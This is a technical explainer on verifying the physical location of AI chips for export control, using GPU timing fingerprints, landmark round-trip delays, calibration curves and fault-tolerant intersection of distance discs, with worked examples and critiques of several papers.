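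If a chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could save it and send it again. The verifier therefore gives the program a number, called a seed, that determines which thread races on each unit and how long it waits first. The same chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed, which Tee and Happel confirmed on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds. Before a chip went on sale, the verifier would record its fingerprints for a large set of unpredictable seeds. Afterwards, it would send the chip one of those seeds, never the same one twice, and compare the answer with the record.

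Registering each chip could take nearly 12 hours of measurement. One check a day for five years would require 1,825 seeds, each with eight runs, as in Tee and Happel's main experiment, at about 2.9 seconds per run. Chips already in use would also need registering, at a time when the verifier was certain which chip it had. Having a chip returned to an embassy at short notice might provide that opportunity.

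### Telling 24 chips of one model apart

For the main experiment, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud provider and ran the program 10 times on each with each of 2 seeds, making 480 runs. They measured the distance between two fingerprints *a* and *b* by adding up the differences between corresponding entries:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They then assigned each check to the chip with the closest registered fingerprint for that seed, and averaged the results over the different ways of dividing the runs.

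| Method | Checks assigned to the right chip | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two runs, using the closer match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Chips of the same model are the hardest to tell apart. These results are good evidence that H200s differ measurably, but weaker evidence about how the method would perform on a whole fleet. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if the 480 single runs and 240 pairs were independent trials, but all the runs come from the same 24 chips, and ten runs on one chip provide little information about other chips. Tee and Happel themselves call for tests on more GPUs and seeds.

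The experiment also tested something slightly different from what a verifier needs to know. It matched each fingerprint to the most similar of 24 known chips, which always produces a match, even for a chip that nobody has registered. A verifier checking a location claim already knows which chip should reply and has to decide whether the match is close enough, which requires a cut-off. Fingerprints from the same H200 were usually close together but occasionally far apart, so a strict cut-off would sometimes reject the right chip and a loose one might accept the wrong one. Using the better of two runs makes it easier for the right chip to pass, but it also gives a wrong chip two chances to pass.

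The fingerprint would have to stay stable through shipping, power cuts, temperature changes and years of heavy use, and this is still largely untested. Tee and Happel suggest that a verifier could correct for some of the drift or record fingerprints under several conditions.

### A slow fingerprint and a fast clock

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to the distance limit. A fingerprint run takes about 2,900 milliseconds. If the verifier counted all of that as travel time, the limit would be 290,000 kilometres, far more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

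The verifier therefore has to subtract the time the computation takes, and to keep the error below 600 kilometres, it would need to predict that time to within 6 milliseconds, or about 0.2%. Tee and Happel give the approximate time but not how much it varies. They also point out that even if the time never varied, an owner might find a way to finish the computation sooner. Finishing 1% sooner would make the chip appear 2,900 kilometres closer than it is.

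The verifier could instead time a quick exchange and take the fingerprint separately. It would then know that some nearby machine had replied quickly and that the right chip had replied slowly from an unknown location. It would still need proof that both replies came from the same device. A key in the chip could provide that proof, but the verifier uses fingerprints because the key might not be trustworthy.

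This seems a more serious obstacle than the error rate, which more runs could probably reduce. Fingerprints are more useful for inspecting chips in person until someone produces one that is much faster, or one whose duration is very predictable and hard to shorten. An inspector can wait three seconds, and could use the fingerprint to confirm that a server with the right label contains the right chip.

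### Two dies from different products

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) begins with a customer who rents a GPU and suspects that the provider has substituted another. Many rented GPUs give customers no access to the manufacturer's attestation, so the customer needs a test that ordinary software can run.

The test measures how many clock cycles each streaming multiprocessor takes to fetch data from different places in memory. These multiprocessors sit at different points on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, so the delays form a map of the chip. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 maps. Every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first, and a multiprocessor's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. The maps were impressively stable, but the test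 covered only six hours on one machine that was not moved.

To test whether the maps could distinguish two chips, they compared the RTX 5090, which has 170 units, with an RTX PRO 6000, which has 188. They first rescaled each unit's measurements to remove overall differences in speed, leaving only the shape of the pattern. They then assigned each of the 358 units to the chip containing the other unit with the most similar pattern. All 358 assignments were correct.

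But these two chips are different products, and a verifier could tell them apart by counting their units. Identifying an individual chip requires telling it apart from others of the same model, and the experiment does not show that the method can distinguish two RTX 5090s. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite earlier research as evidence that chips of the same model differ. Tee and Happel's result is more relevant to whether such chips can be distinguished, but it comes from a different measurement and does not show that these maps would work equally well.

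The maps may be better at identifying the type of chip that answered. Using a related test, Alpay and Alpay found a single memory domain in an older V100, two equal groups of 66 units in an H200, and two groups of 74 in a B200, whose package joins two dies. A verifier could use such differences to detect a cheaper model passed off as an expensive one. They tested only one chip of each type, but the layout is part of the design, so it should vary much less between chips of the same type than a fingerprint does.

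Alpay and Alpay also used timing to locate some of the rented machines, and recorded the fingerprint and network evidence in one certificate. They argue that this prevents a machine elsewhere from answering for the chip, because that machine could not reproduce the chip's map. The argument holds only if the map is part of the timed reply. In the B200 test, the landmarks timed replies from a network port on the rented machine, and the GPU measurement was separate. The certificate makes later changes to either record detectable, but it does not prove that the GPU was next to the port.

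### When the identity check fails

Suppose the four-millisecond reply to the Kuala Lumpur landmark carries a valid signature, but the signing key is registered to a different chip. The timing still shows that some machine is within 400 kilometres of the landmark, but the chip in question could be in the next rack or in another country. Its feasible region is as large as it was before the exchange, and the location claim is undecided unless the verifier has other evidence.

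A failed signature or a poor fingerprint match has the same effect. None of these failures shows that the chip has moved, since the cause may be a repair, an old registry entry or a noisy measurement. The verifier should investigate the failure separately from the timing result. It should also repeat the identity check before taking more measurements, because extra landmarks don't help locate the chip if a different machine is answering.

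## Turning reply times into a map region

Once the signature checks out, the verifier knows which chip replied and can work out how far from the landmark it could have been. The landmark records on its own clock when its message leaves and when the reply arrives, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a clock in the owner's building.

### The distance limit

Let *T* be the round-trip time, *v* the speed of the signal and *d* the straight-line distance between landmark and chip. The message has to travel at least *d* on the way out, and the reply at least *d* on the way back. In time *T* a signal covers at most *vT*, so

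2*d* ≤ *vT*, and therefore *d* ≤ *vT*/2.

The right-hand side is the distance limit. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to it in optical fibre and 150 in a vacuum, where signals travel about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds gives a limit of 1,000 kilometres at fibre speed and 1,500 at vacuum speed.

Halving the round-trip time gives a valid limit on distance even if the two legs took different times. If the message took seven milliseconds to arrive and the reply three to return, the two together still covered at least 2*d*. Any time the chip spends preparing its reply is also counted as travel, which makes the limit looser but still valid. IAPS, in its later paper on implementation, uses half the round-trip time to estimate the one-way delay, and that estimate does depend on similar speeds in both directions.

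### Which speed gives a guarantee

Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther from the landmark than the vacuum limit, provided the landmark is where the verifier thinks it is and reports its times honestly.

The fibre limit assumes that no part of the journey used anything faster than ordinary fibre. Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS doubts that many owners would use such links, because they take a lot of effort and switching between them and fibre adds delay. That seems right for a shell company but less certain for a state. A private fibre line is easier to get, but it cannot beat the limit because light travels no faster in it than in any other fibre.

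The guarantee reduces precision. In a worked example from IAPS, a landmark in Osaka times a reply from a chip in Tokyo. The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka at fibre speed. That narrowly excludes China, whose north-eastern tip is less than 1,000 kilometres from Osaka. At vacuum speed, the circle's radius grows to 1,400 kilometres and it includes Shanghai, so the verifier can no longer rule out that the chip is in China.

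IAPS tried the vacuum limit on some real network times and expected it to leave correctly located chips unconfirmed often, perhaps in more than half of cases. The estimate is rough and comes from a moderate amount of experimenting, but it explains why most work on timing uses the fibre speed or an even tighter limit.

### A landmark in Seoul

The formula also gives the slowest reply that is still useful near a border. If a landmark is *b* kilometres from forbidden territory, the reply must arrive in less than 2*b*/*v* for the landmark's circle to stop short of the border.

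Seoul is about 38 kilometres from North Korea. For a landmark in Seoul to show that a chip is not in North Korea, the chip must reply within 0.38 milliseconds if signals are assumed to travel at fibre speed, or 0.25 milliseconds at vacuum speed. China is about 385 kilometres from Seoul at its nearest point, so the limit for ruling it out is 3.85 milliseconds at fibre speed.

Real networks are slower than this. In mid-2024 a typical round trip between Microsoft's data-centre regions in Seoul and Busan took 10 milliseconds, although the two cities are only about 325 kilometres apart. If a chip in Busan took that long to reply to a landmark in Seoul, the timing would show only that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres of Seoul, an area that includes Beijing, Shanghai and all of North Korea.

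The round trip took about three times as long as light would need in a straight fibre. If its replies were proportionally as slow, a landmark in Seoul could rule out North Korea only for chips within about 13 kilometres of it. Ruling it out for the same chip in Busan would be much easier with a landmark in Busan, which is more than 300 kilometres from the border, so any reply within 3 milliseconds would be enough.

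In the Osaka example, the 933-kilometre circle covers part of North Korea. IAPS discounts that part because a chip there would be very unlikely to reply to Osaka so quickly over the country's poor connections. This is a sensible judgement, but it relies on knowledge of North Korea's networks as well as the timing.

### Why a slow reply proves so little

Congestion, detours and deliberate waiting can slow a reply, but nothing can make it travel faster than the physical limit. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near, while a slow one could come from either a nearby or a distant chip.

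IAPS reports that round trips averaged about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times farther from Seoul. At fibre speed, a 356-millisecond round trip limits the distance to 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply this slow doesn't rule out any location.

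In the second half of the Osaka example, someone has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometres. The circle now includes Shanghai but still includes all of Japan, so the claim that the chip is in Japan is undecided. An honest owner in Tokyo with a bad connection could have produced the same result.

This one-sidedness makes the test hard to pass dishonestly. If the fibre assumption holds, the owner of a diverted chip can add delay to turn a failed check into an undecided one, but not into a pass. IAPS therefore suggests a hard time limit. If a reply takes longer than that, the verifier treats a restricted location as still possible.

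Added delay is a bigger problem for methods that calculate a single most likely point than for methods that draw a region using only upper limits on distance. IAPS cites research in which added delay shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. When a region uses only upper limits, extra delay enlarges the circle around each landmark, but the circle still contains the chip's true location.

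### Placing the landmarks

The first step is to choose where to put the landmarks. IAPS would rent servers from cloud companies, mostly in countries that legally import many chips and near the borders of restricted countries, with especially dense coverage in Taiwan and South Korea. According to the 2024 report, several landmarks per region should be enough in the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because restricted countries are far away. In East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe, one landmark might cover only a single city and its surroundings.

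A landmark also needs a short network route to the chip. Some internet providers send domestic traffic through another country and back, so a server across town can look hundreds of kilometres away. IAPS therefore prefers data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a paper on locating cloud servers, describes earlier work in which nearby, well-spread landmarks gave more accurate results than distant ones chosen at random, and fewer were needed.

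### Keeping the fastest reply

Each landmark then times the chip repeatedly and keeps the shortest time. A measurement has two parts:

*T*ᵢ = *T*₀ + *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ ≥ 0.

*T*₀ is the fixed time for the route, and *q*ᵢ is the delay that queueing added to measurement *i*. Every measurement gives a valid limit on the distance, and the smallest gives the tightest. If three replies take 10, 12 and 31 milliseconds, the fastest puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, while their average would give a limit of almost 1,800.

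*Internet Location Verification* (2018), a survey of these techniques, gives 10 to 20 measurements as typical. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), a system for checking where internet hosts are, uses 20. More measurements remove more of the queueing delay, but they can't remove a detour that every message takes. IAPS traced a route from Moscow to New York that went back and forth through Scandinavia and Germany, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of about 7,500. If the reply comes back the same way, the limit can't fall below 11,050 kilometres, even with no queueing.

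### Drawing the discs and intersecting them

Each landmark's distance limit defines a disc on the map, with the landmark at the centre and the limit as the radius. The chip must be in all of the discs at once, so the feasible region is their intersection:

*F* = *D*(*L*₁, *r*₁) ∩ *D*(*L*₂, *r*₂) ∩ … ∩ *D*(*L*ₙ, *r*ₙ),

where *D*(*L*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) is the disc of radius *r*ᵢ around landmark *L*ᵢ.

The chip that answered a Kuala Lumpur landmark in four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it, a disc that includes Singapore, about 310 kilometres away. Suppose a second landmark, in Penang, gets a reply in five milliseconds, which gives a disc with a radius of 500 kilometres. This rules out Singapore, which is nearly 600 kilometres from Penang. The chip could still be in Medan, across the strait in Indonesia, which is inside both discs, so the replies don't establish that it is in Malaysia.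 A third landmark might settle that, since each added disc can only shrink the region or leave it unchanged.

Many checks need only the disc around one landmark. The Kuala Lumpur disc excluded mainland China, and a single disc can also refute a false location claim. In *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ran 42 servers in 29 countries for 20 days in August 2026 and timed the internet-scanning machines that contacted them. They looked up 113,655 of the scanners' addresses in two commercial location databases. For 6,852 of them, or 6%, at least one database gave a location farther from a server than the fibre limit allowed, even with a margin for uncertainty about the servers' own positions. This is good evidence that internet address records deserve little weight on their own.

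### Calibrating delay against distance

Real messages rarely travel in straight lines through empty networks, so discs based on the physical limit are usually much larger than they need to be. Calibration is meant to shrink them. The distances between landmarks are already known, so the landmarks can time messages to one another and record which delay goes with which distance. A verifier does this before timing any chips and repeats it regularly because networks change.

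Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2004), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, introduced the standard way of doing this. Each landmark plots its delay to every other landmark against the distance between them. It then draws the straight line that lies as close as possible to the points while staying below all of them. The line may not be faster than light in fibre, and it may not start below zero. It represents the best speed the landmark has observed. If the line is *T* = *a* + *md*, a reply that takes time *T* gives the limit

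*d* ≤ (*T* − *a*)/*m*.

Suppose a landmark's line starts at 2 milliseconds and rises by 1.5 milliseconds for every 100 kilometres. A 10-millisecond reply then gives a limit of about 530 kilometres, just over half the fibre limit.

Gueye and colleagues tested this on 42 hosts in Western Europe and 95 in the United States, treating each in turn as the host to be located. The median distance between the centre of the region and the host's true position was 22 kilometres in Europe and 95 kilometres in the United States. In Europe, 80% of the regions were no larger than 10,000 square kilometres, while in the United States 80% were no larger than 100,000, which is slightly more than the area of Portugal. Adding landmarks beyond about 30 did little to reduce the average error.

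Every region in these tests contained the host, but Gueye and colleagues appear to have fitted the lines using all the hosts, including the one they then tried to find. A line that lies below a host's own data point cannot underestimate the distance to that host, so the region was more or less guaranteed to contain it. Locating a host that was left out of the calibration would be a harder test.

Ye and colleagues provide something closer to that. They fitted lines using only their own 42 servers, then drew discs for 62,930 scanners that had contacted at least three of them. For 11% of the scanners, the discs had no point in common. Either at least one disc was too small, typically because the scanner had a faster route than any between the servers, or several machines in different places shared the scanner's address. Fitted lines do fail, then, on machines that were not used to fit them.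 The 11% is an underestimate, because a disc can be too small and still overlap the others.

Sheng and colleagues replace the line with a curve. For any delay, they take the greatest distance that the landmark has recorded at that delay or a shorter one, and join these points into a curve that never falls, which they call a monotone mapping. A curve can follow the data more closely than a straight line, which has to clear every point with a single slope, so that one unusually fast route increases the distance it allows at every delay. In one landmark's data, for example, a delay of 30 milliseconds went with distances from about 400 to 1,500 kilometres, whereas the fibre limit would allow 3,000.

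Sheng and colleagues get the best results from servers within 2,000 kilometres. But using only these would exclude distant servers with quick connections, and a host near one of those could then pass as local. They therefore also include any more distant server that replies faster than the slowest nearby one.

IAPS recommends this kind of calibration for AI chips, using a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed points. About one pair in twenty will then be farther apart than the curve allows. If these errors were independent, a chip timed by ten landmarks would have about a 40% chance of being outside at least one of its discs. The errors are probably not independent, but a verifier who intersects many discs still needs a more cautious curve than one who relies on a single disc.

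### How much calibration helps

Sheng and colleagues used 450 landmarks to compare the three mappings on 450 hosts in the United States whose claimed locations were true. For each host, they calculated the greatest distance from its claimed location that the reply times allowed. They counted the location as valid if that distance was under 1,000 kilometres.

| Mapping | Distance limit for a given delay | What has to be true | Honest hosts validated at 1,000 km |
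|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time | No part of the route is faster than fibre | About 67% |
| Fitted line | Read from a straight line below all the calibration points | The route to the chip is no faster than the line | About 85% |
| Monotone curve | Greatest distance recorded at that delay or less | The route to the chip is no faster than the best calibration routes with similar delays | About 95% |

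The physical limit here is the fibre one. The vacuum limit would have validated fewer hosts.

Calibration evidently makes a large difference, but the percentages measure how small the regions were, not how often they contained the host. A mapping that halved every disc would validate even more hosts, while leaving some of them outside their own regions. The best evidence against this worry is a separate test of the monotone curve, which used false claims that 206 hosts in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba were in the mainland United States. None of them passed at 1,000 kilometres. Sheng and colleagues count the 5% of correctly located hosts that failed as misclassified, but a verifier who can answer "undecided" would check them again.

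None of these tests included a host with an unusually fast private connection, which is where the mappings differ most. Such a host can reply sooner than a fitted line or curve predicts for its distance, because both describe the public internet, but it cannot reply sooner than the fibre limit allows. A disc that is too small can also hurt an honest owner, because a well-connected data centre might fall outside its own region.

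It would make sense to calculate the region both ways, with the fibre limit alone and with calibration. If the fibre limit alone shows that the chip is on the right side of the border, the verifier doesn't need calibration. If only the calibrated region shows this, the conclusion depends on the owner having an ordinary connection, and the verifier should record that assumption with the result.

### Locating a B200 and a V100

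Alpay and Alpay, whose fingerprinting experiments used rented GPUs, also used the fibre limit, without calibration, to try to locate two of the machines. The first contained an Nvidia B200, and its provider said it was in Sofia, Bulgaria.

In the first attempt, they obtained round-trip times between the machine and 30 of 48 vantage points at known locations. The smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which corresponds to a round-trip time of nearly 32 milliseconds. They then checked whether the discs excluded decoy sites, where the machine was known not to be. They report rejecting 9 of 11 decoys, but the 11 include Sofia itself, so the only real decoy they failed to reject was Reykjavik, about 3,700 kilometres from Sofia.

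The second attempt used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measurement devices around the world. After one probe was discarded for an impossible reading, measurements from 168 probes placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoys. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine must be within 79 kilometres of that probe. The 79-kilometre figure is more dependable because it follows from one reply time and the speed of light in fibre, while the 44-kilometre figure also depends on how the replies fit together.

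They repeated the exercise with an older V100 at another site. Using 167 landmarks, they placed the machine within 270 kilometres of its declared location and again rejected all 11 decoys. The smallest disc had a radius of 298 kilometres.

| Test | Landmarks that gave a time | Radius of smallest disc | Distance from claimed site | Decoys rejected, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, first attempt | 30 | 3,168 km | Not given | 9 of 11 |
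| B200, second attempt | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The decoys were easy to reject because most were on other continents, in places such as Sydney, Tokyo and São Paulo, and none of those on the published list was in a country next to Bulgaria. The Serbian border is only about 50 kilometres from Sofia, so even a 79-kilometre disc might not show which country the machine was in. Neither provider showed any sign of trying to hide anything. The tests are good evidence that public equipment can locate a cooperative machine to within a region, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work if the owner resisted.

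### What landmark density changed

The smallest disc in the second B200 attempt had a fortieth of the radius of the smallest disc in the first, and so about a 1,600th of the area. Density was not the only difference between the attempts. In the second, the probes timed the machine from outside with a different kind of message, because the machine did not answer ordinary pings. Networks often give pings low priority, which could have slowed some replies in the first attempt.

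The V100 test shows the effect of landmark distance separately from that of landmark numbers. It used almost as many landmarks as the second B200 test, yet its smallest disc was nearly four times as wide. Alpay and Alpay attribute this to the distance of the nearest landmark, and the formula supports that explanation. If the nearest landmark is 250 kilometres from a chip, no disc can be smaller than 250 kilometres, however many landmarks are farther away.

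This may be why adding many landmarks brings modest returns. When Sheng and colleagues increased the number of landmarks from 37 to 450, the share of honest hosts they could validate at 1,000 kilometres rose from about 85% to 95%. Replacing the fitted line with the monotone curve brought the same gain without extra servers. The additional landmarks helped more at short range, where the share validated to within 100 kilometres rose from about 25% to 45%. Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a greater variety of internet providers among the landmarks, which makes it more likely that at least one landmark has a good route to the host.

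Ye and colleagues found a steeper improvement as the number of servers rose. They measured each region by the radius of a circle with the same area. The median radius was 7,442 kilometres for scanners timed by three or four servers, 1,039 for those timed by 10 to 19, and 427 for those timed by 20 or more. Some of this gain is an artefact, because the medians leave out scanners whose discs had no common point, which made up 7% of the first group and 36% of the last. They conclude that their method is better at refuting locations than at finding them, which suits a verifier who only has to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country.

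For such a verifier, a few landmarks in the right cities are more useful than hundreds spread evenly over the globe. How densely landmarks must be placed depends on the border. A disc as small as the V100's, drawn around a landmark in Seoul, would exclude China with almost 90 kilometres to spare. Even the B200's 79-kilometre disc, the best result in either test, would reach well into North Korea.

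## When landmarks disagree or do not answer

When discs are intersected, a single disc that is too small or has the wrong centre can exclude the chip's true location from the feasible region, however many other discs are right. Alpay and Alpay had this problem when 169 RIPE Atlas probes timed their rented B200. A probe registered far away received a reply in under a millisecond. Taken literally, that reply put the machine within 100 kilometres of the probe's registered location, so the 169 discs could not all share a common point.

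### How a disc comes to exclude the chip

If discs drawn at the fibre limit have no common point, ordinary measurement noise cannot be the cause, because extra delay only enlarges a disc. A landmark's recorded position or reported times may be wrong, part of the route may not have been fibre, or a different machine may have answered.

Calibrated discs can also fail when the calibration data are noisy. If the network around a landmark is congested while it collects these data, messages will look slower than they usually are. Once the congestion clears, a chip's reply arrives sooner than the calibration predicts for its distance, and the disc comes out too small. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) reduced this risk by preventing any landmark's calibration from assuming a one-way speed below 84.5 kilometres per millisecond, about two-fifths of the speed of light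 in fibre.

A wrongly registered landmark puts its disc in the wrong place. RIPE Atlas depends on volunteers to mark their probes' positions on a map and update them after a move. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (Izhikevich, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested those positions against reply times from the root servers of the internet's naming system, whose locations are well documented. Between January 2019 and April 2026, 731 probes, or 2.4% of the total, received replies too quickly to be where their operators had registered them. About half of these were probably at least 1,000 kilometres from their registered positions. The true number of misplaced probes is probably higher, because the test cannot detect one with a slow connection.

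Operators are often slow to correct these errors. Half of those who corrected a position took more than 13 weeks, and one probe stayed registered in California for over three years while its reply times suggested it was on the east coast. A misplaced probe can also cause errors in whatever it helps to locate. In a year of measurements by RIPE's own location service, 28 misplaced probes put 1,125 internet addresses at risk of being assigned to the wrong city. Probes in commercial hosting networks were about two and a half times as likely as others to fail the test, and some of their operators knew where the server was only from what the hosting company told them. This matters for locating AI chips because IAPS would rent its landmarks from cloud companies.

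A landmark is dishonest if its operator or an intruder makes it report false times or a false position. The time an honest landmark reports can be too long but not too short, because the chip can't sign a reply to a message it hasn't yet received. A dishonest landmark can report any time, including one short enough to make a distant chip appear nearby.

Any of these faults can produce a contradiction or, worse, a consistent but wrong location. Suppose a landmark registered in Bangkok is really in Kuala Lumpur, and so is the chip. The chip replies to it in one millisecond, so the verifier draws a disc with a radius of 100 kilometres around Bangkok. A second landmark, correctly registered in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply in four milliseconds, which gives a radius of 400 kilometres. The cities are nearly 1,200 kilometres apart, so the discs don't meet and the verifier knows that something is wrong.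 But if congestion had slowed the second reply to 13 milliseconds, its disc would have reached 1,300 kilometres and covered Bangkok. The verifier would have found a small overlap in the wrong country and seen no sign of a fault.

### Why averaging is a poor remedy

Averaging works when errors fall on both sides of the truth and roughly cancel, but nearly all errors in reply times make them too long. If one honest landmark shows that a chip is within 100 kilometres of its claimed site and another shows that it is within 900, the 100-kilometre limit is valid by itself, and averaging the two to get 500 discards most of that information.

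If some readings are false, the average may not even be a valid limit. Suppose a chip is 300 kilometres from its claimed site. Three honest landmarks give limits of 310, 330 and 350 kilometres, and two dishonest ones give 40 and 60. The average is 218 kilometres, which excludes the chip's true location.

Methods that estimate typical distances instead of upper limits have a similar weakness. Weinberg and colleagues compared several methods on 190 computers whose owners had given their locations. Gueye and colleagues' calibrated discs produced regions that contained the computer in 90% of cases. Spotter, a more elaborate method that estimates the average distance for each delay and how much that distance varies, missed by more than 10,000 kilometres in half of cases. Most of the volunteers had used a web browser on Windows, which added long delays, so the test favoured methods that ignore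 slow replies. A verifier who can't choose the chip owner's network should probably prefer methods that ignore slow replies as well.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

When discs conflict, the verifier can find the place that the most discs cover and discard the discs that don't cover it. Alpay and Alpay did this with the B200. Of the 169 discs, 168 were consistent with one another, so they discarded the impossible one and calculated the region from the rest. They attribute the bad reading to a wrongly registered probe, which is plausible because 1.2% of RIPE Atlas probes were detectably out of place in April 2026, and a set of 169 would contain about two such probes on average.

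Weinberg and colleagues apply the rule in two stages, because they trust the fibre limit more than the calibration.

1. For each landmark, they draw a large disc at the fibre limit and a smaller, calibrated one.
2. They find the largest set of fibre-limit discs that share a common point, and take the area those discs share.
3. They discard any calibrated disc that does not touch this area.
4. They find the largest set of the remaining calibrated discs that share a common point. The area these discs share is the feasible region.

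With these stages and the speed floor, each of the 190 regions contained its computer. That result is less impressive than it looks, because they designed the changes after seeing the failures on the same 190 computers.

They then applied the method to 2,269 servers run by seven VPN companies, which route customers' traffic through other countries. They called a company's claim credible if the whole region was in the advertised country, false if none of it was, and uncertain otherwise. After using lists of data centres and network records to settle some uncertain cases, they judged 989 claims credible, 638 false and 642 uncertain, so a method that allowed only yes or no would have had to guess for more than a quarter of the servers.

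The survey also contains evidence that the regions sometimes exclude a server's true location. Twenty of the servers were almost certainly in one data centre, because they shared a company, a network and a block of addresses. Their regions had no point in common, so at least one must have been wrong. Weinberg and colleagues had to time these servers indirectly, by sending messages through them, which may have added errors that direct timing of a chip would avoid.

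Consistent-set fitting works well against isolated mistakes, which are unlikely to agree with one another, but it doesn't guarantee the right location when dishonest landmarks coordinate. Suppose two of ten landmarks are dishonest. The eight honest discs all cover the chip's true location, but because honest discs are often large, seven of them might also cover some other place. If both dishonest discs cover that place too, nine discs cover it and only eight cover the true location, so the largest consistent set is in the wrong place.

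### Ignoring the tightest limits

BFT-PoLoc, Sheng and colleagues' system, assumes the worst case. The verifier first decides how many landmarks, *f*, could be wrong or dishonest, then ignores the *f* tightest limits in every direction.

1. Each landmark times the host repeatedly, keeps the fastest reply and converts it into a distance limit.
2. The verifier picks a direction from the claimed location. For each landmark, it calculates how far the host could be in that direction without leaving the landmark's disc.
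3. It sorts these directional limits from smallest to largest, discards the *f* smallest and keeps the next one.
4. It repeats this for every direction. The limits it keeps trace the boundary of the feasible region, and the largest of them is the farthest the host could be from its claimed location.

The calculation in step 2 is trigonometry. Let *r*ᵢ be the distance limit from landmark *i*, *c*ᵢ the distance from that landmark to the claimed location, and γᵢ the compass bearing from the landmark to the claimed location. In direction θ, the limit is

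*R*ᵢ(θ) = √(*r*ᵢ² − *c*ᵢ² sin²(γᵢ − θ)) − *c*ᵢ cos(γᵢ − θ).

If a landmark is 300 kilometres due west of the claimed location and its distance limit is 500 kilometres, the host could be at most 200 kilometres due east of the claimed location, 400 due north or 800 due west. One landmark can therefore give a tight limit in one direction and a very loose one in another, so the rule treats each direction separately.

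The formula works only for discs that cover the claimed location. An equivalent rule without that restriction keeps every point on the map that at least *n* − *f* of the *n* discs cover. In the example with two dishonest landmarks out of ten, this rule keeps both the wrong place, which nine discs cover, and the true location, which eight cover. The resulting region is larger than the one from consistent-set fitting, but it still contains the chip.

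### Why trimming is sound

If at most *f* landmarks give a limit that is too small, then at least one of the *f* + 1 smallest limits in any direction is valid, meaning it is no smaller than the host's true distance in that direction. The (*f* + 1)-th smallest limit is at least as large as that valid one, so it is also no smaller than the true distance, and the region can't exclude the host.

Sheng and colleagues also prove that no tighter limit would be safe on the same data, because the *f* smallest limits might all be false and the next one exactly right.

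Their text and formula for the rule differ by one. They write β for the assumed dishonest fraction of the *n* landmarks. In the text, they exclude the β*n* smallest limits, but their formula takes the β*n*-th smallest, which excludes one fewer. The proof matches the formula because it requires fewer than β*n* dishonest landmarks. With ten landmarks and β set to 0.2, the rule in the text protects against two dishonest landmarks, but the formula protects against only one. Choosing *f* as a whole number and taking the (*f* + 1)-th smallest limit avoids the ambiguity.

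### A border 250 kilometres away

Suppose a chip's claimed site is 250 kilometres from a border, and ten landmarks give these limits on how far the chip could be from that site in the direction of the border: 40, 60, 310, 330, 350, 400, 450, 500, 600 and 900 kilometres.

| Wrong or dishonest landmarks allowed for | Limit the verifier uses | Far side of the border |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 km | Excluded |
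| 1 | 60 km | Excluded |
| 2 | 310 km | Not excluded |
| 3 | 330 km | Not excluded |

If the verifier trusts every landmark, the chip is at most 40 kilometres towards the border. Allowing for two dishonest landmarks raises the limit to 310 kilometres, so the chip could be on the far side and the claim is undecided. The measurements are the same, but the conclusion depended on two landmarks that the verifier no longer relies on. The paper's off-by-one error also matters here, because with β at 0.2 its text gives a limit of 310 kilometres and its formula gives 60.

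The two landmarks that gave the tight limits may well be honest, and they could be the only ones near the data centre. If so, trimming has discarded the best evidence available. To exclude the far side while allowing for two dishonest landmarks, the verifier would need at least three limits below 250 kilometres. In general it needs *f* + 1 well-placed landmarks wherever one would otherwise be enough, so tolerating faults requires the most extra landmarks near borders, where they already have to be dense.

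### How many bad landmarks to allow for

A verifier has to choose *f* from what it knows about the landmarks, because it cannot work out the right value from the reply times. It should count every landmark whose limit might be too small for any reason, including bad calibration. With the calibration that IAPS recommends, about one limit in twenty is too small even when everyone is honest. If those errors were independent, allowing for two bad limits among ten would cut the chance of excluding the chip's true location from about 40% to about 1%. But a calibration error could then use up the allowance the verifier meant for dishonesty.

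Counting landmarks can also mislead when several share an operator. Izhikevich and colleagues flagged a probe as misplaced only if its replies were too fast for root servers run by two different operators. Without that rule, they would have wrongly flagged 53 probes near Santiago, Chile, because one root server was listed in Concepción, about 400 kilometres away. The server's operator provisionally agreed that it was probably in Santiago. A verifier that rents 20 landmarks from one cloud company should likewise consider whether a single mistake or intruder could affect all 20.

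Sheng and colleagues assume that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. But BFT-PoLoc selects only landmarks within 2,000 kilometres of the claimed location, so dishonest landmarks clustered near that location could make up a larger share of those used in a check.

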